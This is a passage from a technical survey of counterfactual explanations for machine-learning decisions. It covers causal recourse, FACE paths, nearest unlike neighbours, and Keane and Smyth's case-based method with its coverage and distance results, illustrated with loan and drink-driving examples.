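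Ignoring causes can also make advice fail. If rice growers follow a counterfactual and move their paddy to higher ground, the temperature will also drop, and the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making exactly the listed changes leads to the counterfactual only if none of the changed features affects another feature. They also prove that if the causal model is known, the easiest action found with it never takes more effort than one read off a counterfactual.

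Karimi and colleagues compared the two methods on German credit records. Under the standard counterfactual, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would have had to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 people refused credit, the standard advice required 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. However, Karimi and colleagues calculated effort using causal equations they had fitted to the data themselves, so the figures don't show that the advice would work for real borrowers.

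The proofs need the right causal model, which lenders rarely have. Suppose the applicant in the table saves only 10% of any raise. The $10,000 raise then adds $1,000 to the balance, the lender's total comes to $215,000, and the lender refuses again. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, a library for comparing counterfactual methods, say that the guarantee of least-effort advice is vacuous in practice for this reason. A method that ignores causes also makes a causal assumption, namely that no feature affects any other, so the difficulty does not justify ignoring causes.

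### From features to real actions

Even a correct causal model only relates features to each other, while people take actions such as changing jobs. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that features do not correspond neatly to actions. Someone told to "earn more" could find a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these may affect other features that the lender uses.

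Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to five points for each year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in the job for two years has 50 points, so "If you earned $50,000, you would be approved" is true. But if the applicant gets that salary by changing jobs, the years in the job fall to zero and the total is still 50. If the applicant stays another year, a raise of only $5,000 is enough. The explanation leaves out the length of employment, so the applicant may not know that it matters. The conjunctive counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues would help, because they list the features that must stay as they are.

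Barocas and colleagues also doubt that distances in the data can stand in for effort. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, but neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular person. Percentiles have the same problem. A lender could estimate that difficulty better by learning more about people's health, families and plans, but it would be intruding on their privacy to respect their autonomy.

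A less intrusive option is to ask applicants what they can change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they mark the features they cannot change and rank the rest by difficulty before the system suggests anything. This helps the system account for how hard each change would be, but an applicant may still not know which actions would change a feature.

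Leaving out fixed features has a drawback too. If a decision depended largely on race, a list of actionable changes could hide this and lead the applicant to believe the outcome was under their control. Someone who wants to contest the decision needs the counterfactual about race, even though nobody can act on it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises a broader concern, that recourse usually begins after someone has chosen the goal, such as credit or admission. A method can find the easiest way to get a loan without checking whether the person would be better off with one.

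### What a real case adds

A retrieved case shows that someone has had a particular combination of values, and it can reflect dependencies that nobody has modelled. If people who earn more tend to save more, approved customers earning $85,000 will tend to have larger balances than those earning $75,000, and a retrieved record will include both differences. But it won't show which one causes the other. An applicant might try to save the extra $3,000 without getting the raise, or the customer's savings might come from an inheritance.

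The record also doesn't show that this applicant can make the suggested change. Kothari and colleagues give a small example of 150 loan applicants with two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can only change from no to yes. The most accurate model rejects only the 42 people for whom both are true. For each of them, the nearest unlike neighbour is a real person who differs in one feature, being either under 60 or a first-time applicant, and none of the 42 can become either.

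The obvious remedy is to filter the case base before measuring any distances, keeping only records that match the query on every fixed feature and differ in the permitted direction on the one-way features. Indirect features need more care. For example, a higher credit score is acceptable only if the record also differs from the query in ways that could have raised the score.

Filtering reduces the number of candidates quickly. Suppose a lender has 1,000 approved customers. If half share the applicant's sex, a fifth of those share her birthplace, and a quarter of the remainder have the same number of children, 25 are left. If one in five of these is her age or up to two years older, only five remain, and they may have very different finances. One can relax the filter by ignoring a fixed feature and keeping the applicant's own value for it, but this produces a synthetic counterfactual, and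 one has to run the model again to check its outcome.

An experiment by Budde and colleagues shows how severe the loss can be even for a method that may invent values. They used simulated loan applicants with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Their reference method knew the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results. They then let each person change only some of the four features, chosen at random:

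| Features a person could change | Share who got valid, plausible advice |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 1 | 22% |

A faster method that treated plausibility as a preference rather than a requirement still found valid advice for 99% of people with two changeable features, but only 48% of its suggestions met the plausibility test. A retrieval method that returns only real records has a similar limitation to the stricter method, and it is also restricted to the records the lender has stored.

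An empty result from retrieval therefore doesn't prove that a person has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues note that a feasible change may exist even if no training record shows it. Audits that rely on records have the same weakness. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking only observed people can miss possible applicants who have no recourse, or wrongly suggest that a whole group has none when some members do. Its method covers every possible applicant within a region, but only for linear classifiers.

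### FACE and paths through real records

In *FACE* ("Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations"), Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) try to show that a real case exists and that a person could get to it from the query. They consider a change more achievable if it can be made in small steps, with records of real people at every stage. They therefore prefer to recommend a distant record that can be reached this way over a nearer one separated from the query by a gap with no records.

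The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the density p̂ of the data, which is high where there are many similar records.
2. Treat each record as a point in a graph. Link two records if they are no more than a distance ε apart and the rules allow a person to move from one to the other. The rules can exclude links between people of different sexes, for example, or links that would make someone younger.
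3. Give each link a weight that increases with its length and decreases with the density at its midpoint.
4. Mark as targets the records that the model puts in the wanted class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
5. Find the path from the query to a target with the lowest total weight, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths. Return the record at the end of it.

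In their experiments on artificial data, the weight of a link between records xᵢ and xⱼ is:

wᵢⱼ = −log p̂((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) × d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Suppose the density estimate ranges from 0 to 1. A single link of length 1 across a gap with density 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6, using natural logarithms. Three links of length 0.5 through a region with density 0.5 have a total weight of about 1.04. FACE chooses the second path even though it is 50% longer.

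The rules can vary by person. If an applicant is unwilling to divorce, the system removes every link that involves a divorce and searches again. The returned record is a native counterfactual. A FACE path starts from the person who wants the explanation, whereas the chain in Laugel and colleagues' test of justification connects a counterfactual to a real record in the same class.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial two-dimensional data and on images of handwritten digits. On the artificial data, FACE found no counterfactual under strict settings, a good one under looser settings, and a bad one under the loosest, so the result depends on choices such as ε. On the digits, the path went from an image of a zero through other zeros to an eight. Neither test involved a person trying to make a suggested change.

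### What the path does not guarantee

Each point on a FACE path is usually a different person, recorded once. If a lender has customers at every income from $30,000 to $60,000, the path between the two incomes will be dense, but perhaps no customer ever moved along it. The lower earners may be shop assistants and the higher earners nurses. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which extends FACE, therefore describes the link between such a path and actionability as a hypothesis.

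Density also measures how common a position is, not how hard it is to reach. A dense path might take fifteen years to follow, and an easy step might look difficult because few people have taken it. The causal objection applies to every link, since moving to the next record may require changes that the person cannot make independently. FACE does not turn the path into instructions either. To compare it with methods that recommend a sequence of actions, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) applied the changes in the final record in random order.

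FACE weights each link in its graph by the density at the link's midpoint, so a link can cross a sparse area elsewhere. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) offers a strict alternative, which requires every point along a link to be dense enough, and a looser one, which uses the average density. It also builds a graph only around the query and a chosen counterfactual. This avoids the problem of size in FACE, where a full table of links between 100,000 records would have 10 billion entries.

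The constraints can also fail in practice. When Pawelczyk and colleagues ran FACE on census data with a neural network, it had a constraint-violation score of about 1.4, compared with 0.17 for DiCE. Their version of FACE could hold only yes-or-no features fixed, so it could not hold age fixed, which may explain much of the difference.

Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to find out how closely their suggestions match the changes people really make. Testing this would require records that follow the same people over time, including those who tried to change and failed, but an ordinary case base records each person only once.

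## How often a dataset already contains a good counterfactual

The simplest case-based method is to retrieve the query's nearest unlike neighbour. This is fast because it takes only one distance calculation per record. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, used such lookups to detect images unlike those in a network's training data. On a dataset with 100 classes of image, finding an image's nearest neighbour in every other class took about 9 milliseconds on a 28-core processor.

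Retrieval always returns a result if the dataset contains a record of another class, but that record may be far from the query. On a dataset with ten kinds of image, Stoica and colleagues also tested NICE, a method from Brughmans and colleagues that copies values from a real neighbour into the query. The average relative distance, measured inside the network, was 0.32 for the real neighbours and 0.14 for NICE's mixtures.

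The nearest record may also differ from the query in many features. Suppose one approved customer differs from an applicant by 0.02 on each of ten scaled features, for a total distance of 0.2. Another differs only in income, by 0.3. Ranking by distance returns the first customer, and the applicant has to read ten differences. A system that allows at most two differences, the limit Keane and Smyth set, has to apply that limit before ranking and may have no records left.

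### What counts as "unlike"

A record's recorded class can differ from the model's prediction for it, so methods define an unlike neighbour in different ways. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) return the closest training record whose recorded class differs from the model's prediction for the query. Stoica and colleagues return the closest record for which the model predicts a different class than it does for the query. Brughmans and colleagues also require that this different prediction match the record's recorded class.

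Suppose the DeepDrink app predicts that a driver is over the limit, and its case base contains three similar people:

| Stored drinker | Distance from the driver | Breath test | App's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1 | Under | Over |
| Ben | 0.2 | Over | Under |
| Carl | 0.3 | Under | Under |

Zhu and colleagues' rule returns Anna, who is not a valid counterfactual because the app would put her over the limit too. Stoica and colleagues' rule returns Ben, whom the app would put under the limit. But Ben was actually over it, and a driver who copied him might set off drunk. Brughmans and colleagues' rule returns Carl, who is a valid counterfactual and really was under the limit, but is the furthest away.

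The three rules agree if the model classifies every stored record correctly. They differ where it makes mistakes, which is often close to the decision boundary, where many nearest unlike neighbours also lie. Zhu and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for queries in regions where the classes overlap, where they found that neighbours with a different recorded class tend to be closer. But two nearly identical people there can have different outcomes by chance, and a model may well put both in the same class. The closest counterfactuals are therefore the ones that most need checking against the model.

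### Earlier case-based explanation

Researchers in case-based reasoning had noticed the problem of noise much earlier. In *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004) suggested that users could learn from similar cases with different outcomes because, unless noisy data are the cause, the features that differ explain the different outcomes.

Other work from this period explained a prediction with a case from the query's own class, and used the decision boundary to choose that case. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, argued that a case between the query and the boundary can be more convincing than the nearest neighbour. For example, a driver who has drunk six units may doubt that he is over the limit. A similar man who was over the limit after six units is a reasonable precedent, but one who was over after only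 five is a stronger one, because the driver has drunk more than he had. Such a case works like a semi-factual, because it implies that the driver would probably still have been over the limit with one unit less.

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, report that an expert preferred Doyle and colleagues' choice to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. The drawback was that an expert first had to specify, for every feature and class, how much a difference in either direction would add to a case's value as an explanation.

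Cummins and Bridge avoided this work by using the nearest unlike neighbour to locate the boundary. If the boundary lies between the query and that neighbour, the record most similar to the neighbour within the query's own class should be close to the boundary. They tested this on data about 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs. In 20% of trials, the method found no suitable case and used the nearest neighbour instead. When it did find one, 27 of 30 staff and students judged its case more convincing than the one from the expert-weighted system, and two preferred the latter.

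They also found that an unlike neighbour can lie on the wrong side of the boundary. Their classifier used a vote among the three records nearest to the query, so two records of one class could outvote a closer record of the other. The boundary would then lie beyond the outvoted record. They therefore accepted an unlike record only if it was further from the query's nearest like neighbour than the query was, which excludes unlike records between the query and that neighbour.

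A model that predicts a number has no class boundary, so Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, chose cases by the features that mattered most near the query. Their system works as follows:

1. Change the query's features one at a time and ask the model for a prediction after each change.
2. Fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the altered inputs closest to the query.
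3. Use the size of each feature's coefficient as its weight when searching the original records for a similar case.

Blood alcohol shows why the weights need to be local. The level rises after the last drink and then falls. While it is rising or falling, the time since that drink strongly affects the prediction. Near the peak, time has almost no effect, so the search can ignore small differences in it and match people on other features. The same weights could help rank unlike neighbours, although a feature that hardly matters at the query may matter more between the query and the decision boundary.

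### A count over twenty datasets

None of this work established how many good counterfactuals a case base contains. Keane and Smyth counted them in 20 datasets often used in case-based reasoning research, all from the UCI repository, a public collection maintained by the University of California, Irvine. In each dataset, they compared pairs of records from different classes and counted the features on which each pair differed. Two values matched only if they were exactly equal.

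Six of the datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Unlike pairs | At most two differences | Three or four differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 19 million | 1.5% | 26% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 7,500 | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Votes | 435 | 17 | 44,800 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 855,300 | 0% | 5.1% |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 15.6 million | 0% | 0% |
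| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 10,800 | 0% | 0% |

In 19 of the 20 datasets, fewer than 1% of unlike pairs had at most two differences; in the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% did. Keane and Smyth then generated many more case bases from a mechanical model of blood alcohol, sampled over 50 of them, and found good counterfactuals to be just as scarce. Smyth and Keane later cited the count as evidence that good native counterfactuals are rare.

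### Why a share of pairs can mislead

Exact matching makes good counterfactuals look scarcer than they are. The Abalone dataset contains several continuous measurements of shellfish, such as length and weight, so few pairs can match exactly on all but two features. Keane and Smyth acknowledge that exact matching is conservative for such data.

However, it does not explain the result for Votes, a dataset of how members of the US House of Representatives voted on a series of bills. These features are categories, so exact matching is the natural choice, yet only 0.3% of pairs had at most two differences. Members of the two parties usually disagreed on more than two bills. A classifier can often separate two classes because their members differ in several ways, and those differences also make sparse native counterfactuals harder to find.

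A bigger problem is that Keane and Smyth counted pairs, but a person who wants an explanation needs only one good counterfactual. Each Abalone record has about 3,700 records in other classes. If each record had one good counterfactual, good pairs would make up about 0.03% of the total. The published table rounds to a tenth of a percent, so it would show 0%, even though retrieval could find a good counterfactual for every prediction.

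The number of good pairs also doesn't determine how many records have a good counterfactual, because pairs can share records. If 0.01% of Abalone's 15.6 million pairs were good, that would be 1,560 pairs. The 4,177 records can form only about 8.7 million distinct pairs, so the published total seems to count each pair in both directions, which leaves 780 distinct good pairs. If no two of these pairs shared a record, 1,560 records, or 37%, would have a good counterfactual. But if 28 records of one class each formed a good pair with the same 28 records of another, there would be 784 good pairs and only 56 records, about 1%, with a good counterfactual.

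### Explanatory coverage

Keane and Smyth also define a measure that counts queries, called explanatory coverage. They modelled it on predictive competence, which describes how many future problems a case-based system can solve. For a case base C:

coverage set(C) = {c′ ∈ C : explains(c, c′) for some c ∈ C other than c′}

coverage(C) = |coverage set(C)| / |C|

Here explains(c, c′) is true if records c and c′ belong to different classes and differ in at most two features. The coverage set therefore contains every record that has a good counterfactual in the case base, and coverage is the fraction of records in that set.

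For example, suppose a lender has three refused applicants and two approved ones, which makes six unlike pairs, and two of these pairs are good. If both good pairs involve the same approved customer, three of the five records have a good counterfactual and coverage is 60%. If they involve different refused applicants and different approved customers, coverage is 80%. The share of good pairs is one third in both cases.

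Keane and Smyth counted nearly equal values as matches when they calculated coverage. With a tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of Abalone records had a good counterfactual. In a dataset on liver disorders, only 4% did, even with a slightly looser tolerance of 0.025. Across five datasets with tolerances of 1–2%, coverage averaged about 11%. It was 6% in one of the five, a wine dataset with 6,400 records and 12 features.

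These figures are better evidence than the count of pairs that good counterfactuals are scarce. On average across the five datasets, plain retrieval would fail to find a good counterfactual for about nine in ten queries. But five datasets are a small sample, and Abalone's coverage was about five times that of the liver data.

The figures may also overstate how often good counterfactuals exist. With a 2% tolerance, two Abalone records can differ slightly in all eight of the features that count as matching. The class may depend on one of those small differences, so such a pair does not prove that changing the other two features is enough to change the class. Checking this would require running the model on the query with only those two values changed. The definition also uses recorded classes, so some counterfactuals in the coverage set may not change the model's prediction. It also allows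 changes that a person cannot make, such as becoming younger.

The limit of two differences is strict, however. In the blood-alcohol data, allowing a third would raise the share of acceptable pairs from 1.5% to about 24%. Keane and colleagues mention three differences as one possible rough limit for a benchmark, and say that the test of whether one case explains another needs a better basis in psychology. They found that coverage was reported for only 22% of the 100 methods they reviewed, and that its definition varied.

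### Larger datasets and more features

More records can only help a particular query, because each new one might be a good counterfactual. More features usually hurt, because each gives two records another chance to differ. A simple model shows how strong the two effects can be. Suppose that two records in different classes have a one-in-two chance of matching on each feature, independently of the others. With p features, the chance that they differ in at most two is:

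(1 + p + p(p − 1)/2) / 2ᵖ

The three terms count the ways to have no differences, one difference and two differences. If this chance is P and the query has M unlike records, the chance of finding at least one good counterfactual is 1 − (1 − P)ᴹ:

| Features | Good pairs | Coverage with 1,000 unlike records | With 10,000 | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
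| 20 | 0.02% | 18% | 87% | About 100% |
| 30 | 0.00004% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

With 20 features, a hundredfold increase in records raises coverage from 18% to nearly 100%, while the share of good pairs stays at 0.02%. With 30 features, coverage is only 4% even with 100,000 unlike records.

Real data do not follow this model closely. Features are often related, so two people who match on one are more likely to match on others, and good counterfactuals may be more common than the table suggests. Continuous features make them less common, because they match far less than half the time unless the tolerance is wide. The wine data had only 12 features and thousands of records, yet coverage was 6%. In the two UCI datasets with the most features, Sonar with 60 and Ionosphere with 34, every unlike pair differed in at least five features. Both also had fewer than 400 records, so we can't tell from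 them what a much larger case base would contain.

How many features change also depends on the table's design. If a lender stores monthly income, annual income and the ratio of debt to income, a single raise changes all three and exceeds the limit of two. Removing the redundant features would raise coverage without adding customers to the dataset.

Smyth and Keane later reported coverage for ten datasets, but for counterfactuals that their method constructs, so these figures do not update the earlier ones for native counterfactuals. A lender could measure native coverage on its own data by treating each past applicant as a query and searching the other records for a good counterfactual. To make the result useful to applicants, the lender would need to use the model's predictions as the classes and exclude records that differ from the query in a feature the applicant cannot change.

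## Building a counterfactual from an earlier pair of cases

Few queries have a good native counterfactual, but most case bases contain some pairs of records that are good counterfactuals of each other. Keane and Smyth's method uses these pairs as templates for new counterfactuals. *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation* (Temraz and Keane, 2021) gives a simple example. A lender once refused a $10,000 loan to a 30-year-old female accountant who earned $35,000, and granted the same loan to another 30-year-old female accountant who earned $40,000. It now refuses the loan to a 30-year-old male teacher who earns $35,000. The successful accountant differs from him in gender, job and income, which is too many differences for a good counterfactual. But the two accountants differ only in income, so the method changes only the teacher's income, constructing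 a male teacher who earns $40,000, and checks whether the lender's model would approve his loan.

The constructed teacher is a synthetic counterfactual, and an endogenous one, because each of his feature values comes from a real person.

### Explanation cases

Keane and Smyth call such a pair an explanation case. Two records x and x′ form one if they belong to different classes and differ in at most two features:

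xc(x, x′) ⇔ class(x) ≠ class(x′) and diffs(x, x′) ≤ 2

The features the two records agree on are the match features, and the rest are the difference features. For the accountants, income is the only difference feature. Each pair gives two explanation cases, because either record can come first. The accountants' pair helps to explain refusals when the refused accountant comes first, and approvals when the successful one does.

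An explanation case provides a choice of which features to change and a real value for each. Keane and Smyth suggest that the choice may reflect causal or other relationships in the domain. Temraz and Keane give another reason to keep the number of differences small: the fewer values the method copies into a query, the more likely it is to preserve the dependencies between the copied features and the rest. This makes absurd combinations less likely, but the method doesn't check for them.

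The number of explanation cases depends on the matching tolerance. Keane and Smyth's test used a tolerance of 1–2%. Temraz and Keane let values match if they differ by no more than 10% of the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. If incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, two incomes that differ by $2,000 match. A wider tolerance gives the method more templates, but in more of them an ignored difference may be what separates the classes.

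### The algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. **Collect.** Compare the records in different classes and store every pair that differs in at most two features. This can be done before any query arrives.
2. **Retrieve.** For a query p, find the explanation case (x, x′) whose first record, x, is most similar to p and in the same class.
3. **Reuse.** Build a candidate p′ that has the query's own values on the match features and the values of x′ on the difference features.
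4. **Check.** Ask the model for the class of p′. If it differs from the class of p, then p′ is a good counterfactual.
5. **Revise.** If the class has not changed, keep the same difference features but take their values from the query's nearest neighbours in the class of x′. Try these neighbours in order of distance until the model's output changes. If none of them changes it, the method has failed for this query.

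If D is the set of difference features, the candidate in step 3 is:

p′ⱼ = x′ⱼ if feature j is in D, and p′ⱼ = pⱼ otherwise

The candidate therefore differs from the query in at most two features, no matter how much the query differs from x′. The revision step stays within this limit because it changes only the features in D.

Keane and Smyth also considered revising a candidate by pushing the values of the difference features further from the query. They chose instead to copy values from neighbours because those values occur in real cases.

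### Two drivers

Suppose the DeepDrink app tells an 84 kg man that he is over the limit. The case base contains two 80 kg men who form an explanation case, and the one who was over the limit is the closest match to the new driver:

| Feature | Stored man, over | Stored man, under | New driver | Constructed counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 84 kg | 84 kg |
| Drinking time | 1 hour | **1.5 hours** | 1 hour | **1.5 hours** |
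| Gender | Male | Male | Male | Male |
| Stomach | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Result | Over | Under | Over | Under |

The stored men differ only in drinking time, so the method copies the 1.5 hours and keeps everything else about the new driver the same. If the app puts the result under the limit, the driver learns that he would have been under if he had drunk the same amount over 1.5 hours. The stored man who was under the limit would have been a worse explanation, because he differs from the driver in weight, drinking time and units.

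The second driver is a 60 kg woman who drank 5 units in an hour on an empty stomach, and the app puts her over the limit too. The most similar explanation case consists of two 64 kg women who each drank 4.5 units on an empty stomach. One drank them in an hour and was over the limit, and the other took two hours and was under. The method copies the two hours to the new driver, but suppose the app still puts her over the limit, which could happen because she is lighter than the stored women and drank more.

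The method now turns to the women under the limit who are most similar to her. All of them drank on an empty stomach. The distances below use the same scaling as before, with a range of 5 hours for drinking time and 10 units for alcohol, and a range of 150 kg for weight:

| Stored woman, under the limit | Distance from the driver | Stored woman's drinking time | App's verdict on the driver with that time |
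|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kg, 4.5 units | 0.28 | 2 hours | Over |
| 68 kg, 3 units | 0.30 | 1.25 hours | Over |
| 57 kg, 4 units | 0.62 | 3.5 hours | Under |

The first row is the woman from the explanation case, whose drinking time has already failed to change the verdict. The second woman was under the limit because she had drunk less, so her drinking time doesn't change the verdict either. The third woman's drinking time of 3.5 hours does, so the method returns the driver's own data with that drinking time.

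Perhaps three hours would have been enough, but none of the neighbours had that value. The size of the suggested change depends on which values happen to be in the case base.

Revision can also help when the first candidate is already valid. If another man similar to the first driver was under the limit after an hour and a quarter, the method could try that time as well. If the app accepts it, the driver would have a closer counterfactual than an hour and a half.

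### The 2020 test

Keane and Smyth tested the method on five datasets using ten-fold cross-validation. In each round, a random tenth of the records served as queries and the rest supplied the explanation cases. They measured coverage and relative distance, and averaged the results over the rounds. Relative distance is the distance from a query to its constructed counterfactual, divided by the average distance between records and their good native counterfactuals in the same dataset. A value above 1 means the constructed counterfactual is further away than the average good native one.

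| Source of the counterfactual | Average coverage | Average relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Native pairs only | About 11% | 1, by definition |
| Values copied from the nearest explanation case | Just over 40% | About 1.2 |
| Values from neighbours as well | Just under 94% | About 1.1 |

On the wine dataset, just 559 explanation cases, used as templates, were enough to raise coverage from 6% to almost 90%.

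Most of the gain came from revision. Copying values from the nearest explanation case failed for more than half the queries, so the template usually identified features that could change the outcome but did not provide suitable values for them. The revision step can try one neighbour after another, so it searches over values from real cases for one or two chosen features. The 94% therefore shows that some combination of those values nearly always changes the model's output. It does not show that the successful neighbour was similar to the query or that the recombined values remain plausible.

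In the liver data, counterfactuals with values copied from the explanation case were 55% further from the query than the native average. Revised counterfactuals were closer than the native average in three of the five datasets, but their relative distance averaged about 1.1 over all five, so the other two must have averaged more than 1.25. When Keane and Smyth took the closer counterfactual wherever both steps had produced one, the relative distance fell below 1 in every dataset.

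That is a good result, but the native average comes from the small minority of records that already had a good counterfactual, while the constructed counterfactuals are mostly for queries that had none. A relative distance below 1 therefore does not mean that the method improved on a native counterfactual for the same person.

Keane and Smyth used distance as a proxy for usefulness, reasoning that a closer counterfactual is more likely to help. They did not test the explanations with users, and said that determining whether a counterfactual makes an ideal explanation would require a series of trials with real users.

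### Using several explanation cases

The original method relies on a single explanation case. If that case fails as a template, the method stops, even if the next one would have worked. If it succeeds, every candidate changes the same one or two features, which the person may be unable to change.

The nearest template may not lead to the nearest counterfactual either. The second driver's nearest template led to a 2.5-hour change in her drinking time, a distance of 0.5. Suppose the 68 kg woman in the table, who drank 3 units, also belongs to an explanation case, paired with a woman of the same weight and drinking time who drank 5.5 units and was over the limit. This pair is slightly less similar to the driver than the first, so the original method never uses it as a template. If it did, it would copy the 3 units and keep the driver's drinking time of one hour. If the app puts that candidate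 under the limit, it is a counterfactual at a distance of only 0.2.

Smyth and Keane therefore retrieve the k nearest explanation cases instead of one. For each case, the method builds candidates that keep the query's values on the match features. It copies values for the difference features from x′ and from nearby records in the same class as x′. If each case offers up to m combinations of values, the method can produce up to k × m candidates. The model then classifies each candidate.

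The two papers take the extra values from slightly different places. Keane and Smyth look for neighbours of the query, whereas Smyth and Keane look for neighbours of x′, the second record in the explanation case. The two groups of neighbours will often overlap, since the query resembles x and x resembles x′.

For the driver, the extension gives two suggestions that change different features. The closer one is to have drunk three units instead of five, which she can no longer do tonight. The further one is about waiting, and a system that returned only the closest counterfactual would omit it. The extra candidates are therefore most useful if the system also considers what the person can change.

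### A stricter check of the class

Keane and Smyth accept a candidate if the model gives it any class other than the query's, while Smyth and Keane require it to have the same class as x′, the record whose own values or neighbours' values were used to build the candidate.

As with validity in general, the choice matters only when there are more than two classes. Suppose DeepDrink has three classes, "under", "over" and "far over", and classifies a driver as "far over". The nearest explanation case pairs a man who was "far over" with one who was "under". The method copies the second man's drinking time, and DeepDrink classifies the new candidate as "over". The looser rule accepts this candidate, but the stricter rule rejects it because the second man was "under".

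Smyth and Keane argue that starting from a template for one class and ending in another is questionable, and that the stricter rule keeps the candidate closer to the kind of case it was based on. But the rule also excludes some counterfactuals that are true of the model, such as "You would have been over instead of far over," which might matter if the penalty depended on the class. The stricter rule can therefore lower coverage for the same set of candidates.

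### The 2021 test

Smyth and Keane tested the extension on ten datasets, again using a tenth of the records as queries in each round. They limited the number of explanation cases to twice the number of queries. They trained the model on the records that were not in any selected explanation case. The model was a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones.

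They varied k from 1 to 100 and compared the results with two versions of the original method. The direct version only copies values from the nearest explanation case. The indirect version also tries values from neighbours, and is the same as the new method with k = 1.

| Measure | Change with more explanation cases | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Almost doubled on average, to over 80% in every dataset | Indirect version |
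| Relative distance | Fell to about a third on average | Direct version |
| Diversity | About tripled on average | Indirect version |

These are the best results for each measure, and they came at different values of k. Distance usually kept improving after coverage stopped rising, because an additional template can produce a closer counterfactual for a query that already has one. Values of k between 10 and 20 worked well on all three measures. Smyth and Keane found similar trends when they allowed three feature differences instead of two.

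Raising k adds candidates without removing any, since the 20 nearest explanation cases include the 10 nearest. Coverage therefore cannot fall, and the test measures how much it rises and at what k the gain levels off.

Because coverage cannot exceed 100%, it could almost double on average only if the indirect version had covered about half the queries or fewer in at least some of the datasets. Yet the same basic procedure had averaged almost 94% in the 2020 test. The later test used more datasets, a limited number of explanation cases and the stricter class check, any of which could have lowered coverage, so a single template should not be expected to reach 94% in general.

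Diversity here means the share of all features that appear as difference features in the counterfactuals for a query. In a dataset with ten features, a single template gives a diversity of at most 20%, because it changes no more than two features. With more templates, diversity exceeded 80% in the abalone data and reached 45–50% in datasets on car fuel consumption, heart disease and types of glass. In the credit data it reached only 25–30%. Even many templates will produce similar counterfactuals if most of them change the same few features.

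The direct version is the baseline for distance. The indirect version had a worse average relative distance, even though it has more values to choose from. Smyth and Keane attribute this to its higher coverage, since it found counterfactuals for more queries and these extra counterfactuals were included in the average. Average distance, like average validity, therefore has to be read together with coverage.

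Both papers compare case-based methods only with native counterfactuals or with each other. Smyth and Keane left out perturbation methods mainly because these methods cannot guarantee naturally occurring values, though they thought a direct comparison would be worthwhile. Their test had no human participants either. The two tests support the claim that reusing several pairs works better than reusing one, but they do not show whether a lender should prefer this method to a search that minimises a loss, or whether applicants would understand its explanations better.

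### Two definitions of relative distance

The relative distances in the two papers are not comparable because Smyth and Keane changed the denominator. They divide the distance from the query to its closest counterfactual by the distance between the two records of the explanation case that produced that counterfactual, whereas Keane and Smyth divide by an average over the whole dataset.

The two suggestions for the second driver show the difference. Suppose the case base contains only the three explanation cases from the examples. The distance between the two records in each case is 0.1 for the 80 kg men, 0.2 for the 64 kg women and 0.25 for the 68 kg women, which averages about 0.18.

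| Suggested change | Distance from the driver | 2020 definition | 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours instead of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.18 ≈ 2.7 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| 3 units instead of 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.18 ≈ 1.1 | 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 |

The smaller change is still further away than a typical native counterfactual under the 2020 definition, but it is closer than its own template under the 2021 definition. Both results are correct because the definitions compare it with different things.

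The 2021 definition also makes the threefold improvement harder to interpret. In the example, actual distance falls by a factor of 2.5, from 0.5 to 0.2, while relative distance falls by a factor of about 3.1 because the second template's records are further apart. Averages over a dataset could likewise overstate or understate the change in actual distance, depending on which templates produce the closest counterfactuals.

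The ambiguity continues in Warren, Smyth and Keane's (2022) *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, which first describes the denominator as the distance between the query and the explanation case, and later as the baseline distance between native counterfactuals in the dataset. Anyone comparing published figures needs to check which distance the denominator is.

### Later uses of stored pairs

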